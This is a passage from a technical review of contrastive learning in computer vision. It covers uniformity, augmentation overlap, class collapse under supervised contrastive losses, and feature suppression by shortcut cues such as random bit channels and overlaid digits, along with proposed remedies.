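Another experiment by Wang and Liu makes the dilemma look less strict. They changed the loss to count only the 4,095 or so most similar negatives. On CIFAR-10 at temperature 1, this gave a uniformity loss of −3.86, a same-class similarity of only 0.03 and an accuracy of 84.2%. The ordinary loss at temperature 0.07 gave almost the same uniformity loss and same-class similarity (−3.86 and 0.04), but an accuracy of 79.8%. Uniformity and same-class similarity therefore don't determine how good an encoder is. As they point out, the altered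 loss also reduced the similarity between different classes, and a readout needs only the contrast between same-class and different-class similarity.

Embeddings can be spread evenly and still be well ordered by class. If they fill a 128-dimensional sphere perfectly evenly, a class with a tenth of the images can have a mean similarity between its images of at most about 0.024, even when it has a region of the sphere to itself. Yet ten classes could each occupy such a region, and a linear readout would then separate them without error.

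Uniformity doesn't group images of the same class. If an image of a dog and an image of a lorry swap places on the sphere, along with all their views, the loss stays the same, so something other than uniformity must determine which images become neighbours.

### Overlapping views

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample in which all views of each image have the same embedding and the images are placed at random on the sphere. Alignment is perfect, the spread is even and the loss is at its minimum, but with enough images, classification is hardly better than guessing.

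They argue that this doesn't happen in practice because augmentation makes different images look alike. Tight crops of two car photographs may both show little more than a tyre. If the two crops were identical, they would have to share an embedding. Alignment pulls each crop's embedding towards those of other views of the same photograph, so it also brings the two photographs' embeddings together, even though the loss treats them as negatives.

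Zhang and colleagues describe this with a graph that has a node for every image and a link between any two images that can produce the same view. Two cars don't need a direct link, because a chain of other cars can connect them. If the two views of any photograph are at most ε apart, each link in the chain adds only a small distance. Suppose that every class forms a connected graph, and let D be the largest number of links needed to reach any image of a class from its most central one. The loss of a simple classifier built from the class averages is then at most

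$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{q} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}
$$

where q is the chance that two views in a positive pair belong to different classes, and M is the number of negatives. (Both losses have a constant removed to put them on the same scale.)

The theorem describes a plausible mechanism, but its bound is too loose to guarantee much about a real encoder. On this scale, a perfect ten-class classifier scores only about 0.93 better than an uninformative one. A 1% chance of mismatched views adds 0.4 to the bound, and so does a graph with D = 2 and ε = 0.1.

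The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with random crops as the only augmentation. When each crop kept at least 99% of the image, different images had almost no overlap and readout accuracy was 25%. With crops covering 8% to 100% of the image, accuracy was 75% and 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class. With crops covering 1% to 3%, accuracy fell to 29% and 87.6% of the links joined images of different classes.

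Two photographs almost never produce identical crops, so Zhang and colleagues counted a link whenever two views were sufficiently similar according to a pretrained network. The explanation therefore depends partly on how that network measures similarity. The 25% result also suggests that overlap doesn't fully explain the results, since guessing would give 10%. Even with hardly any overlap, a network that maps similar inputs to similar outputs will preserve some of the images' structure.

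This account gives a reason to expect shortcuts to cause trouble. If every photograph had its own watermark and the watermark survived every augmentation, no two photographs could produce the same view. All the links would disappear, and nothing in the theory would keep photographs of cars together. A background that many classes share can instead create harmful links, such as one between a crop of grass behind a cow and a crop of grass behind a dog.

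### How close is the label-free loss to a supervised one?

Another explanation is that few negatives share the anchor's class. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one negative in 1,000 does, so removing these negatives ought to change little. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) makes this precise. It compares a label-free loss, a close variant of InfoNCE, with a version that uses labels only to leave out same-class negatives. This second loss doesn't push two different dogs apart, but it doesn't pull them together either.

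For C classes of equal size and a temperature of 1, they prove that the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)) for any encoder. This limit is about 0.60 for ten classes and 0.07 for a hundred. At other temperatures τ, the same argument gives e^(2/τ) in place of e², so at temperature 0.1 the limit is about 13 even with 1,000 classes, which is too large to be useful.

The bound also holds for any division of the images into equal-sized groups, as Luthra, Yang and Galanti note. It would apply to 100 random groups as well as to real classes. The closeness of the two losses therefore can't explain why encoders group images of dogs together rather than images from an arbitrary group.

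Grouping same-class images may add little to the label-free loss, depending on the temperature. With 100 equal classes, many images in each, and a sphere with plenty of dimensions, mapping each class to its own point raises the loss above its minimum by about 0.007 at temperature 1, 0.04 at temperature 0.5 and 5.4 at temperature 0.1. At high temperatures the loss barely penalizes grouping, so overlapping views and the network's own biases can determine which images are grouped together. At low temperatures the penalty is strong, which fits Wang and Liu's measurements.

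In practice, encoders trained without labels group images by class without collapsing the classes. Luthra, Yang and Galanti measured the variance within classes relative to the distance between class centres, and found that label-free training reduced this ratio only modestly. But the variance fell by about a factor of ten along the line joining two class centres, which is the direction in which classes get confused. Images of the same class therefore remain spread out, but mostly in directions that don't lead towards other classes.

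Using labels to exclude same-class negatives still improves accuracy. With 100 labelled examples per class for the readout, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.3% for the label-free encoder and 95.6% for the encoder trained without same-class negatives. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 61.7% and 73.7%.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared encoders directly, because two losses can be close in value and still lead to different embeddings. They gave each pair of encoders the same starting weights, batches and augmentations, and measured the similarity of their representations with CKA, a standard index that is 1 for identical structure. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the label-free encoder had a similarity of 0.87 to the encoder trained without same-class negatives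 and 0.043 to one trained with the full supervised contrastive loss.

The agreement was stronger with more classes and higher temperatures, and it declined when training continued much longer. The representations learned without labels resemble those from supervised training that stops pushing same-class images apart, but they look very little like those from supervised training that pulls such images together.

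### One point per class

Supervised contrastive learning pulls same-class images together, which risks class collapse. In an example of collapse from *The Details Matter* (2022), sleeping cats and jumping cats all get the same embedding.

Graf and colleagues proved in 2021 that at the optimum, all images of a class have the same embedding and the class points form a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart and as far apart as possible. Two classes sit at opposite points on the sphere, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With m classes, the similarity between any two class points is −1/(m − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. The embedding space must have at least m − 1 dimensions.

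So the class centres are perfectly spread while each class has collapsed. With many classes, this collapse can have almost no effect on the uniformity loss. At t = 2, ten collapsed classes in a simplex score −2.20, well short of the best possible −3.94 in 128 dimensions, but a hundred collapsed classes score −3.60. With a hundred classes, only one pair in a hundred comes from the same class, so the average changes little if those pairs coincide. Wang and Liu's label-free encoder for CIFAR-100, which also has a hundred classes, scored the same −3.60 at temperature 0.3, where its accuracy was highest among the temperatures they tabulate. (They don't state t, but their highest scores fit t = 2.)

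*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) splits the uniformity loss into pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes, and argues that better uniformity also lowers a supervised loss. The argument replaces each embedding with its class centre, which makes the same-class part constant. It therefore supports spreading the class centres apart but doesn't address differences within a class.

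Spreading the class centres can even cause the collapse. Luthra, Yang and Galanti's loss without same-class negatives doesn't pull different images of a class together, yet they prove that its optimum also puts all images of a class at one point, with the classes at the corners of a simplex. The loss pushes each dog image as far as possible from the images of other classes. The best position is the same for every dog image, and nothing in the loss pushes dog images away from each other.

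This arrangement depends on the classes being equal in size. According to *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026), if some classes are rare enough, their centres merge as well, and the encoder no longer separates those classes.

### How much push between instances is enough?

To keep two dogs distinct, the loss has to push individual dogs apart. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, calculated how strong that push must be. They mix two losses:

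$$
\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}
$$

The supervised part uses different images with the same label as positives, while the self-supervised part uses only views of the same image. Both compare the positive with all images in the set, including those of the same class, so both push same-class images apart somewhat. The weight α runs from 0 (fully supervised) to 1 (label-free).

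The two extremes were already known. At α = 0 each class is a point. At α = 1 every image has its own corner of a much larger simplex, and two dogs are as far apart as a dog and a lorry. Lee and colleagues proved that for every weight in between, the best arrangement belongs to a family with a single parameter, δ. For m classes of n images, the similarity between two images of the same class is

$$
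1 - \delta^2\,\frac{mn}{mn-1}
$$

and the similarity between images of different classes is

$$
-\frac{1}{m-1} + \delta^2\,\frac{m(n-1)}{(m-1)(mn-1)}
$$

The smallest interesting case has two classes with two images each:

| δ | Same-class similarity | Different-class similarity | Within-class variance | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Each class at one point, at opposite ends of the sphere |
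| 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | Four corners of a tetrahedron |
| √1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | A square, with classmates at opposite corners |

The mixed loss never leads to a δ above 1, so it never places images of the same class further apart than images of different classes. The last row is relevant to a competing method discussed below.

Within-class variance is the mean squared distance of a class's embeddings from their centre. Between-class variance measures how far the centres are from the overall mean. For every arrangement in the family, the two add up to 1, so spreading dogs further apart from each other reduces the separation between dogs and other classes.

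When each class has many images, minimising the loss over δ gives a simple formula for the within-class variance at the optimum:

$$
V = 1 - \tau\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\log\left(1 + m\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)
$$

If the right-hand side is negative, V is zero and the classes collapse completely. The condition for avoiding collapse is therefore

$$
\alpha > \frac{m}{m - 1 + e^{m/((m-1)\tau)}}
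$$

With ten classes, the variance is above zero only when α exceeds 0.549 at temperature 0.5 or 0.804 at temperature 0.9, so an equal mix of the two losses isn't enough at either temperature. At temperature 0.5, the variance rises from zero at the threshold to 0.34 at α = 0.75 and 1 at α = 1. At temperature 0.1, an equal mix gives a variance of 0.78.

The threshold exists because two forces compete in a collapsed class. The supervised positives pull same-class images together, while the denominator of the loss pushes them apart. The strength of this push depends on how much of the denominator's weight falls on same-class images. At a low temperature nearly all of it does, because they are the most similar images. At a high temperature, images from other classes take much of the weight, and the push is too weak to separate same-class images.

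In label-free training, a high temperature pushes similar images apart less strongly, which can help. In the mixed loss, however, this weaker push allows the classes to collapse.

Lee and colleagues tested the theory by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10, 50 or 200 images per class in each batch. The measured variances matched the predictions once they set n to the number of images per batch rather than the number in the dataset. This held even though the theorem strictly needs mn − 1 dimensions, more than the 128 of the sphere they used.

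The batch matters because α must exceed 1/n. On ImageNet-100, the formula for large n predicts a variance of 0.54 at α = 0.5 and temperature 0.1, but the trained encoder's variance was 0.13. A small number of same-class images per batch would explain most of this gap, because the prediction falls to about 0.11 with five.

### Does avoiding collapse help?

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 at temperature 0.1 and tested it with linear readouts on eleven other datasets, including birds, flowers, food and textures.

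| α | Within-class variance | Mean accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

A moderate spread within classes gives the highest accuracy, but only by about one percentage point over near-total collapse. Dropping the labels lowers accuracy by six points. The best α also varies by dataset. Accuracy on food photographs rose from 58.0% at α = 0 to 62.7% at α = 0.8, while accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, was highest at α = 0.

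The penalty for collapse was probably small because Lee and colleagues measured the variance after the projection head but attached their readouts to the layer before it. A class can shrink almost to a point on the sphere while its members remain distinguishable in the encoder's output.

Collapse does more harm when the labels are coarse. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu et al., 2022) trained encoders on broad classes, then tested whether a linear readout could recover the finer classes inside them. For CIFAR-10, the training labels were only "animal" and "vehicle", and the readout had to identify all ten original classes. The supervised contrastive encoder scored 51.8%, and InfoNCE without labels scored 77.6%.

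Even this wasn't complete collapse. If an encoder mapped every image to one of just two points, a classifier using its output could give at most two different answers, so it would get at most 20% right on ten equally common classes.

### Which instance goes where

Chen, Fu and colleagues added a class-conditional InfoNCE term to the supervised loss. The term takes the other view of an image as the positive and only images of the same class as negatives, so it pushes each dog image away from other dog images. For two classes, they proved that over a range of weights, an arrangement with some spread in each class has a lower loss than either collapse or a uniform scatter.

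They also argue that spread alone is not enough. Suppose the dogs have separate positions on their part of the sphere. If the network is flexible enough, it can exchange any two dogs without changing the loss, as in Wang and Liu's swap but within a single class. The loss is therefore the same whether the fluffy dogs form a cluster or are mixed evenly among the others.

To identify a subclass such as fluffy dogs, a readout needs their images to be close together as well as distinct from those of other dogs. Chen, Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the readout's error that grows as the subclass gets wider and shrinks as the whole class spreads out. Narrow subclasses require something that keeps similar images close together, and the researchers considered three candidates.

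One option is a smooth encoder, which maps similar inputs to nearby points, but deep networks are flexible enough to break this assumption. Another is augmentation, which relies on a weaker assumption, that the encoder is smooth across augmented views. In the paper's experiments, removing augmentation lowered performance by 35.4 points. The last option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so it has to keep the details needed for reconstruction whether or not the label depends on them.

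Their full method combines the supervised loss, the class-conditional push and an autoencoder whose features they append to the encoder's. These are accuracies on the finer classes, with averages over five datasets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| InfoNCE without labels | 77.6% | 60.5% | 67.6% |
| Supervised plus ordinary InfoNCE | 77.6% | 55.7% | 65.2% |
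| Supervised plus class-conditional InfoNCE | 77.1% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| The same plus autoencoder | 79.1% | 65.0% | 70.5% |

The full method gains 11.1 points over supervised contrastive learning, and 7.3 of those points come from pushing same-class images apart. Most of that 7.3-point gain comes from CIFAR-10, where the push adds 25.3 points, compared with 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of broad classes, two in CIFAR-10 and twenty in CIFAR-100, because fewer classes make collapse easier.

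Plain InfoNCE, which uses no labels (second row of the table), retained the finer classes slightly better on average than the supervised loss with the added push. The push mainly restores distinctions between finer classes that training with labels had removed. The combination clearly outperforms label-free training only with the autoencoder.

The same paper reports a gain of 4.7 points in worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model is least accurate, over JTT (Just Train Twice), a method that retrains a classifier with extra weight on its earlier mistakes. However, the individual results it lists average a gain of 5.7 points. The average gain over supervised contrastive learning is about 8 points, but almost all of it comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the score rose from 66.1% to 89.4%. The score rose by 1.8 points on Waterbirds, a set of bird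 photographs, and fell by 0.7 points on a set of skin lesion images.

Instead of using a simple readout to get these scores, Chen, Fu and colleagues clustered the embeddings to guess each image's subgroup. They then gave the guesses to a separate algorithm that trains a model to do well on the worst-off group. Better embeddings should give better guesses, but on CelebA the guesses were poor (an F1 score of 24.8 out of 100), and the final accuracy was still slightly higher than with the true subgroups. The researchers say that recovering subgroups and protecting the worst one are correlated, but that neither clearly causes the other. The result is weak evidence that spreading out images of the same class removes a spurious cue.

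### An objection to the class-conditional push

Lee and colleagues object that the class-conditional loss can push images of the same class too far apart. On its own, the loss only compares images within a class, so nothing in it keeps dogs apart from lorries. One of its optima is the square in the table above, where the two members of a class sit at opposite corners and each is closer to both members of the other class than to its own partner. They recommend ordinary InfoNCE for the self-supervised part, because the mixed loss then always keeps images of the same class at least as close together as images of different classes.

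The objection is strongest for very small classes. In the general version of that arrangement, images of the same class have similarity −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of images per class, and images of different classes have similarity 0. Same-class similarity is therefore −1 with two images per class, but about −0.005 with 200. With 200, the classes are thoroughly mixed, but images of the same class are hardly further apart than images of different classes. In practice, the supervised part of the loss also works against this outcome. In the experiments by Chen, Fu and colleagues, the class-conditional push did 1.5 points better on average than ordinary InfoNCE with the same supervised loss, so the problem did not arise there.

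### The speed of collapse

Repulsion between images of the same class could preserve their differences in two ways. It could change the arrangement that training converges toward, or it could slow class collapse enough that training stops before the details are lost. The theorems concern the first possibility, and Lee and colleagues measured variance only after training.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti come closest to providing a time course, having tracked the spread within classes over 2,000 passes through the data. The spread fell modestly with the label-free loss and much further when they left out same-class negatives. They report no rates, and the two losses have different optima, so we can't tell from the curves whether the label-free loss slows collapse or leads to a different final spread. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses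 how within-class variance changes under gradient descent, and treats this as a process separate from the fall in training loss. However, it draws on the theory of neural collapse, a similar shrinking of classes in ordinary classifiers, rather than on contrastive learning. None of these studies measures whether uniformity slows class collapse.

Class collapse also depends on how training proceeds. Xue and colleagues found that networks can learn subclass features early in training and lose them later. They also proved that minimizing the training loss does not necessarily cause class collapse on the test data.

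## Random bits and overlaid digits: cues shared by both views

An encoder can match two views of a photograph using any feature that augmentation preserves and that varies between photographs. A dog's breed and the picture's overall tint usually meet both conditions, and InfoNCE rewards encoding either feature, whether or not it is useful for a downstream task.

### Colour distribution

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues suspected that SimCLR could match two crops of the same photograph by their similar colours. When they tested augmentations one at a time, none was enough to learn good representations, even though the encoder could match the views almost perfectly. Among the combinations, cropping with colour distortion stood out.

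Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, removed augmentations from the full set and measured readout accuracy on ImageNet. They compared SimCLR with MoCo, a contrastive method that stores negatives from earlier batches, and with inpainting, which trains a network to fill in missing patches of an image.

| Augmentations | SimCLR | MoCo | Inpainting |
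|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 71.1% | 43.7% |
| Without mirror images | 67.3% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| Without blur | 65.2% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Without colour distortion | 45.7% | 60.4% | 43.5% |
| Cropping only | 40.3% | 59.0% | 42.7% |

Removing colour distortion also makes the training images less varied, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. But the same change barely lowered the accuracy of inpainting, which doesn't match views and so can't use their shared colour distribution as a shortcut. This supports the shortcut explanation, although inpainting was less accurate to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

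*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes a way for the shortcut to return. Its method gives the model an extra variable that describes how two views differ. If that variable can describe any difference, it can record the colour distortion, and the model can again match the views using only low-level image statistics.

### Digits on photographs and digits on a canvas

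Because colour is hard to add to a photograph in measured amounts, Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets whose competing features they could control.

For the first, DigitOnImageNet, they overlaid a handwritten digit from MNIST on each ImageNet photograph. They repeated the digit at nine fixed places so that a copy would usually remain after cropping, then applied SimCLR's normal augmentations. The strength of the cue depends on how many different digit images they used. With only a few, many photographs share the same digit image, so the encoder needs something else to tell them apart.

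As the number of different digit images rose, the readout got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels kept nearly the same accuracy throughout, so the digits weren't hiding the objects.

Chen, Luo and Li built their second dataset, MultiDigits, by placing MNIST digits on a blank canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. When the digits were all the same size, SimCLR's readout accuracy was 98.9% with one digit per canvas and with eight randomly placed digits.

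They then used two digits, keeping one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarging the other. After training, they tested the readout on canvases with a single digit. The SimCLR results here are for temperature 0.2.

| Width of second digit | Small digit, trained with labels | Small digit, SimCLR | Second digit, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
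| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network with random weights scores about 16.5% on the small digit, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it by the end. At temperature 0.05, the decline came later and stopped at 39.9%. Competition from the neighbouring digit grew, but the small digit was just as easy to see in every row, apart from some overlap, and the network trained with labels could still read it. Most of the accuracy loss came between 50 and 60 pixels, which suggests that a modest advantage for one feature can be enough to keep the network from learning another.

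### Random bits

In the third dataset, RandBit, the competing cue is unrelated to what the picture shows. Chen, Luo and Li added b channels to the red, green and blue channels of each colour image. Each added channel is filled entirely with zeros or entirely with ones, and together they encode a random integer for that image. The augmentations altered only the original channels, so both views carried the same bits.

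A few bits were enough to ruin the readout on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced accuracy to that of an encoder that ignores the picture.

Chen, Luo and Li couldn't prevent the problem by varying the batch size from 128 to 8,192 or by using a MoCo queue of up to 131,072 negatives. Replacing InfoNCE with their sliced Wasserstein loss didn't help either, so the problem isn't specific to InfoNCE's formula for spreading embeddings. In preliminary experiments, it also occurred with BYOL, which uses no negatives and trains one network to predict the output of another.

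The exception was a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. The extra bits hardly affected its readout on MNIST. A few random bits don't help reconstruct the shape of a handwritten 7, so the network still had to encode the shape.

### Counting the negatives that remain

A short calculation shows why a few random bits can do so much damage. Suppose the encoder reads only b random bits and must pick the positive out of N = 1,024 candidates. Each negative matches the anchor's bits with probability 1/2^b, so on average (N − 1)/2^b negatives are indistinguishable from the positive.

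Imagine an ideal encoder that rules out every other negative with certainty. If K negatives remain, it has to guess among K + 1 candidates, and its loss is log(K + 1). The logarithm is concave, so the average loss can't exceed the logarithm of the average number of candidates:

$$
\mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}] \le \log\left(1 + \frac{N-1}{2^b}\right)
$$

| Shared bits | Negatives that match by chance | Upper limit on the loss |
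|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With ten bits, the loss falls by at least nine tenths. Everything else in the image, including its colours, objects and their positions, can reduce it by at most another 0.69. With 15 bits, the loss can fall almost no further.

A real encoder can't assign negatives zero probability, because embeddings on a sphere can only be so far apart. This tends to shrink the remaining incentive to learn other features. At temperature 0.2, with 1,024 candidates spread evenly over a 128-dimensional sphere, the loss is about 2.15 even when every image has a distinct embedding. An encoder that encodes only ten bits and spreads its points well has a loss only about 0.10 higher.

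Larger batches help only slightly, because each additional bit halves the number of matching negatives and the batch has to double to make up for it. SimCLR's 16,382 negatives would include about one match at 14 bits. At 30 bits, one match would require more than a billion negatives, which is more images than most datasets contain.

Class labels carry little information by this measure. Ten equally common classes carry 3.3 bits, and ImageNet's thousand classes carry just under ten. An encoder that recognised every ImageNet class perfectly, but encoded nothing else, would do about as well on the contrastive task as one that read ten random bits.

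The count doesn't explain why the encoder learns the bits first, because an encoder that had already extracted ten bits' worth of detail from the picture would gain just as little by adding the random channels. The bits must also be easier to learn than that detail, and a channel with the same value at every pixel is about as easy to learn as a feature can be.

Uniformity offers no protection here. An encoder that reads ten bits can place 1,024 different points on the sphere. If it scatters them at random in 128 dimensions, the uniformity loss at t = 2 is about −3.89, very close to the best possible −3.94. As with a hundred collapsed classes, too few pairs coincide to change the average much. Chen, Luo and Li trained encoders on images made only of bits, using just the part of the loss that spreads embeddings out, and found that it barely improved beyond a few bits.

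### When the cue is a photograph

Random channels are an extreme case, since no camera produces them. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar effect with a more natural cue in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* Their dataset, Colorful-Moving-MNIST, contains short videos of a digit drifting across a photograph from STL-10. Each frame has three features to learn: the digit, its position and the kind of object in the background.

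Tian and colleagues used a sequence of frames as the first view and constructed a single image as the second, so that the two views shared only the features they chose. They trained a separate readout for each feature. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy for digits and backgrounds.

| Features shared by the views | Digit accuracy | Background accuracy | Error in position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
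| Digit | 83.2% | 11.4% | 13.6 |
| Background | 11.4% | 48.3% | 16.1 |
| Position | 42.1% | 12.4% | 4.0 |
| Digit and position | 85.5% | 11.1% | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 11.8% | 46.1% | 16.3 |
| All three | 11.2% | 43.7% | 16.2 |

When the views shared only the digit, the encoder learned it well. Adding a shared background reduced digit accuracy to near chance, even though the views still shared the digit. Adding a shared digit similarly impaired learning of position. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background dominates because it carries more bits, which fits the count above. Digit class alone would leave about 102 of 1,023 negatives indistinguishable from the positive, whereas a particular photograph can rule out nearly all of them.

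Li and colleagues repeated the test with three standard methods, and all three failed in a similar way. Digit accuracy was 14.9% for SimCLR, 15.7% for MoCo and 15.5% for BYOL, while background accuracy was between 47% and 49%. Larger embeddings didn't help.

They also trained networks with labels, and the results qualify the earlier comparisons with supervised training. Supervised training drops features too, but the labels determine which ones it must keep. A network trained on digit labels reached 96.1% on digits and only 11.4% on backgrounds, while one trained on background labels reached 56.7% on backgrounds and 12.9% on digits.

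Suppression is milder when the features overlap. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, SimCLR's readout reached 61.7% accuracy on ethnicity, against 69.4% for supervised learning. The gaps were larger for gender (78.1% against 92.5%) and age (43.9% against 55.5%). Li and colleagues conclude that ethnicity partly suppressed the other two attributes. These are real photographs with no added cue, but they are less direct evidence than the digits that one attribute displaced another.

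### Augmentation as the remedy

Augmentation is meant to deal with such cues, for example by distorting colours or scrambling the extra channels when the encoder uses them as shortcuts. Tian and colleagues proposed that two views should share what the later task needs and as little else as possible. They also found that views can share too little. When they took two patches from the same photograph and increased the distance between them, readout accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels.

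This advice depends on knowing the later task. Replacing the backgrounds in Colorful-Moving-MNIST would make the encoder better at recognising digits but ruin it for recognising backgrounds.

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Dropout*, argue that augmentation doesn't need to remove a feature permanently. They point out that common practice doesn't fit the usual explanation, which is that augmentation teaches the encoder invariance, so that the embedding stays the same whatever the colour or brightness. Anyone who wanted complete invariance to colour could convert every image to greyscale, but most people avoid this because colour is useful for tasks such as identifying birds. Invariance to repeated changes in brightness would be even worse, because enough of them turn every picture black or white, so all pictures would need the same embedding.

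In their account, augmentation works by making each feature unreliable some of the time. The counting argument shows why this could be effective. If a ten-bit cue is missing from one view in a fifth of all pairs, an encoder that relies on it can do no better than chance among 1,024 candidates in those pairs. Those pairs alone add about 0.2 × 6.93 ≈ 1.4 to the average loss, twice the most that other features could reduce the loss when the cue was always present.

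Tamkin and colleagues tested the idea by overlaying shapes, digits or letters on CIFAR-10 images and training SimCLR at temperature 0.1. With the standard augmentations, the digits reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 objects from 86.2% to 58.8%. When they dropped the overlay from some training views, the encoder learned the objects better, and over a range of dropout rates it learned both the objects and the overlays well. Recordings of spoken digits over background noise showed the same pattern.

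They also prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which each feature has its own correlation between the two views. On average, adding noise to one feature makes the next gradient descent step improve the others more. The theorem assumes that the weights are small and that the model has partly learned the feature receiving the noise but hasn't yet learned the others well. It covers one step at a time, but their simulations of whole training runs agree with it.

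Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, give evidence against both explanations. They trained Meta's DINOv2, which makes views agree without InfoNCE's negatives, and applied identical colour changes to all views of an image. Colour was then a reliable cue shared by all views, and a more distinctive one than before. ImageNet accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with the usual augmentations after training on ImageNet, and 0.4 points lower after training on 142 million images. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by adding variety to the training data.

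Their results also show that such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. With settings meant for larger datasets, removing every augmentation except cropping and resizing lowered DINOv2's ImageNet score by 29.1 points, about as much as it had lowered SimCLR's. Part of SimCLR's drop might therefore also be due to tuning. But Moutakanni and colleagues didn't train with InfoNCE, and their result for colour doesn't extend to cues like random bits, which damaged BYOL even though it has no negatives either.

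### Cues that nobody has noticed

Both the invariance account and the dropout account need something to disrupt the shortcut feature. People noticed the colour shortcut because they can see colour. A scanner artefact in a medical image or a quirk in a wearable sensor's readings is much harder to spot.

One option is to learn the augmentations. Tamkin and colleagues used a viewmaker, a second network that alters each image to make the contrastive task as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. Without being given any information about the overlays, the network learned to add scribbles over the digits, letter-like marks over the letters and squares around the shapes. With digits overlaid, the viewmaker raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.8% to 69.3% and digit accuracy from 86.7% to 94.3%. Across CelebA's 40 labelled attributes, it raised the average F1 score from 0.334 to 0.509.

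The viewmaker only partly solved the problem. It reached 84.5% on CIFAR-10 without an overlay, so the digits still lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. With letters overlaid, it did worse on the objects than the standard augmentations did (71.9% against 74.8%). The viewmaker disrupts whatever features the encoder currently relies on, which may belong to a watermark or to the object someone wants to recognise.

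Other methods change the negatives or the loss. According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, one approach from 2024 draws an image's negatives from its own cluster. If those negatives share the easy cue, the model can't use it to tell them from the image. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* replaces InfoNCE with a score that compares the variation between images to the variation between views of one image, and reports better results than SimCLR on simulated data designed to cause suppression. In principle, though, a model could still score well using only a shared cue. Ten random bits can be combined into 1,023 uncorrelated yes-or-no features that match across views, more than enough to fill a 128-dimensional embedding.

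The largest recoveries have come from making the network reconstruct its input. When Li and colleagues added inpainting to contrastive training on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, digit accuracy rose from about 15% to 88.3%, while background accuracy fell by about two points. On FairFace, gender accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction also makes the encoder keep details that no later task needs.

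*Zero-Flow Encoders* tests the strongest form of an unknown cue, a different random patch covering a ninth of every image. On STL-10, SimCLR's readout accuracy fell from 70.2% to 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, scored 56.1%, slightly more than it did without the patches. But on clean images SimCLR was nearly 15 points better than the masked autoencoder, so switching methods to guard against a hidden cue may lose a good deal of accuracy if there isn't one.

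## Colour, shape and texture: equal loss, different features

Random bits are so easy to learn that they keep an encoder from learning the rest of an image. Robinson and colleagues proved that when colour and shape are instead equally well spread over a dataset and equally available to the encoder, it can minimise the InfoNCE loss by recording only colour or only shape.

### Suppressing and distinguishing

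In their model, every image has n features, z¹ to zⁿ, whose values are independent of one another. A fixed process g turns these values into an image x = g(z), and different values always give different images. Write μ(· | zʲ = a) for the distribution of the embeddings f(x) over the sphere when feature j has the value a and the other features vary. The definitions from the introduction then become:

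- The encoder f suppresses feature j if μ(· | zʲ = a) = μ(· | zʲ = b) for all values a and b.
- It distinguishes feature j if μ(· | zʲ = a) and μ(· | zʲ = b) never overlap when a and b differ.

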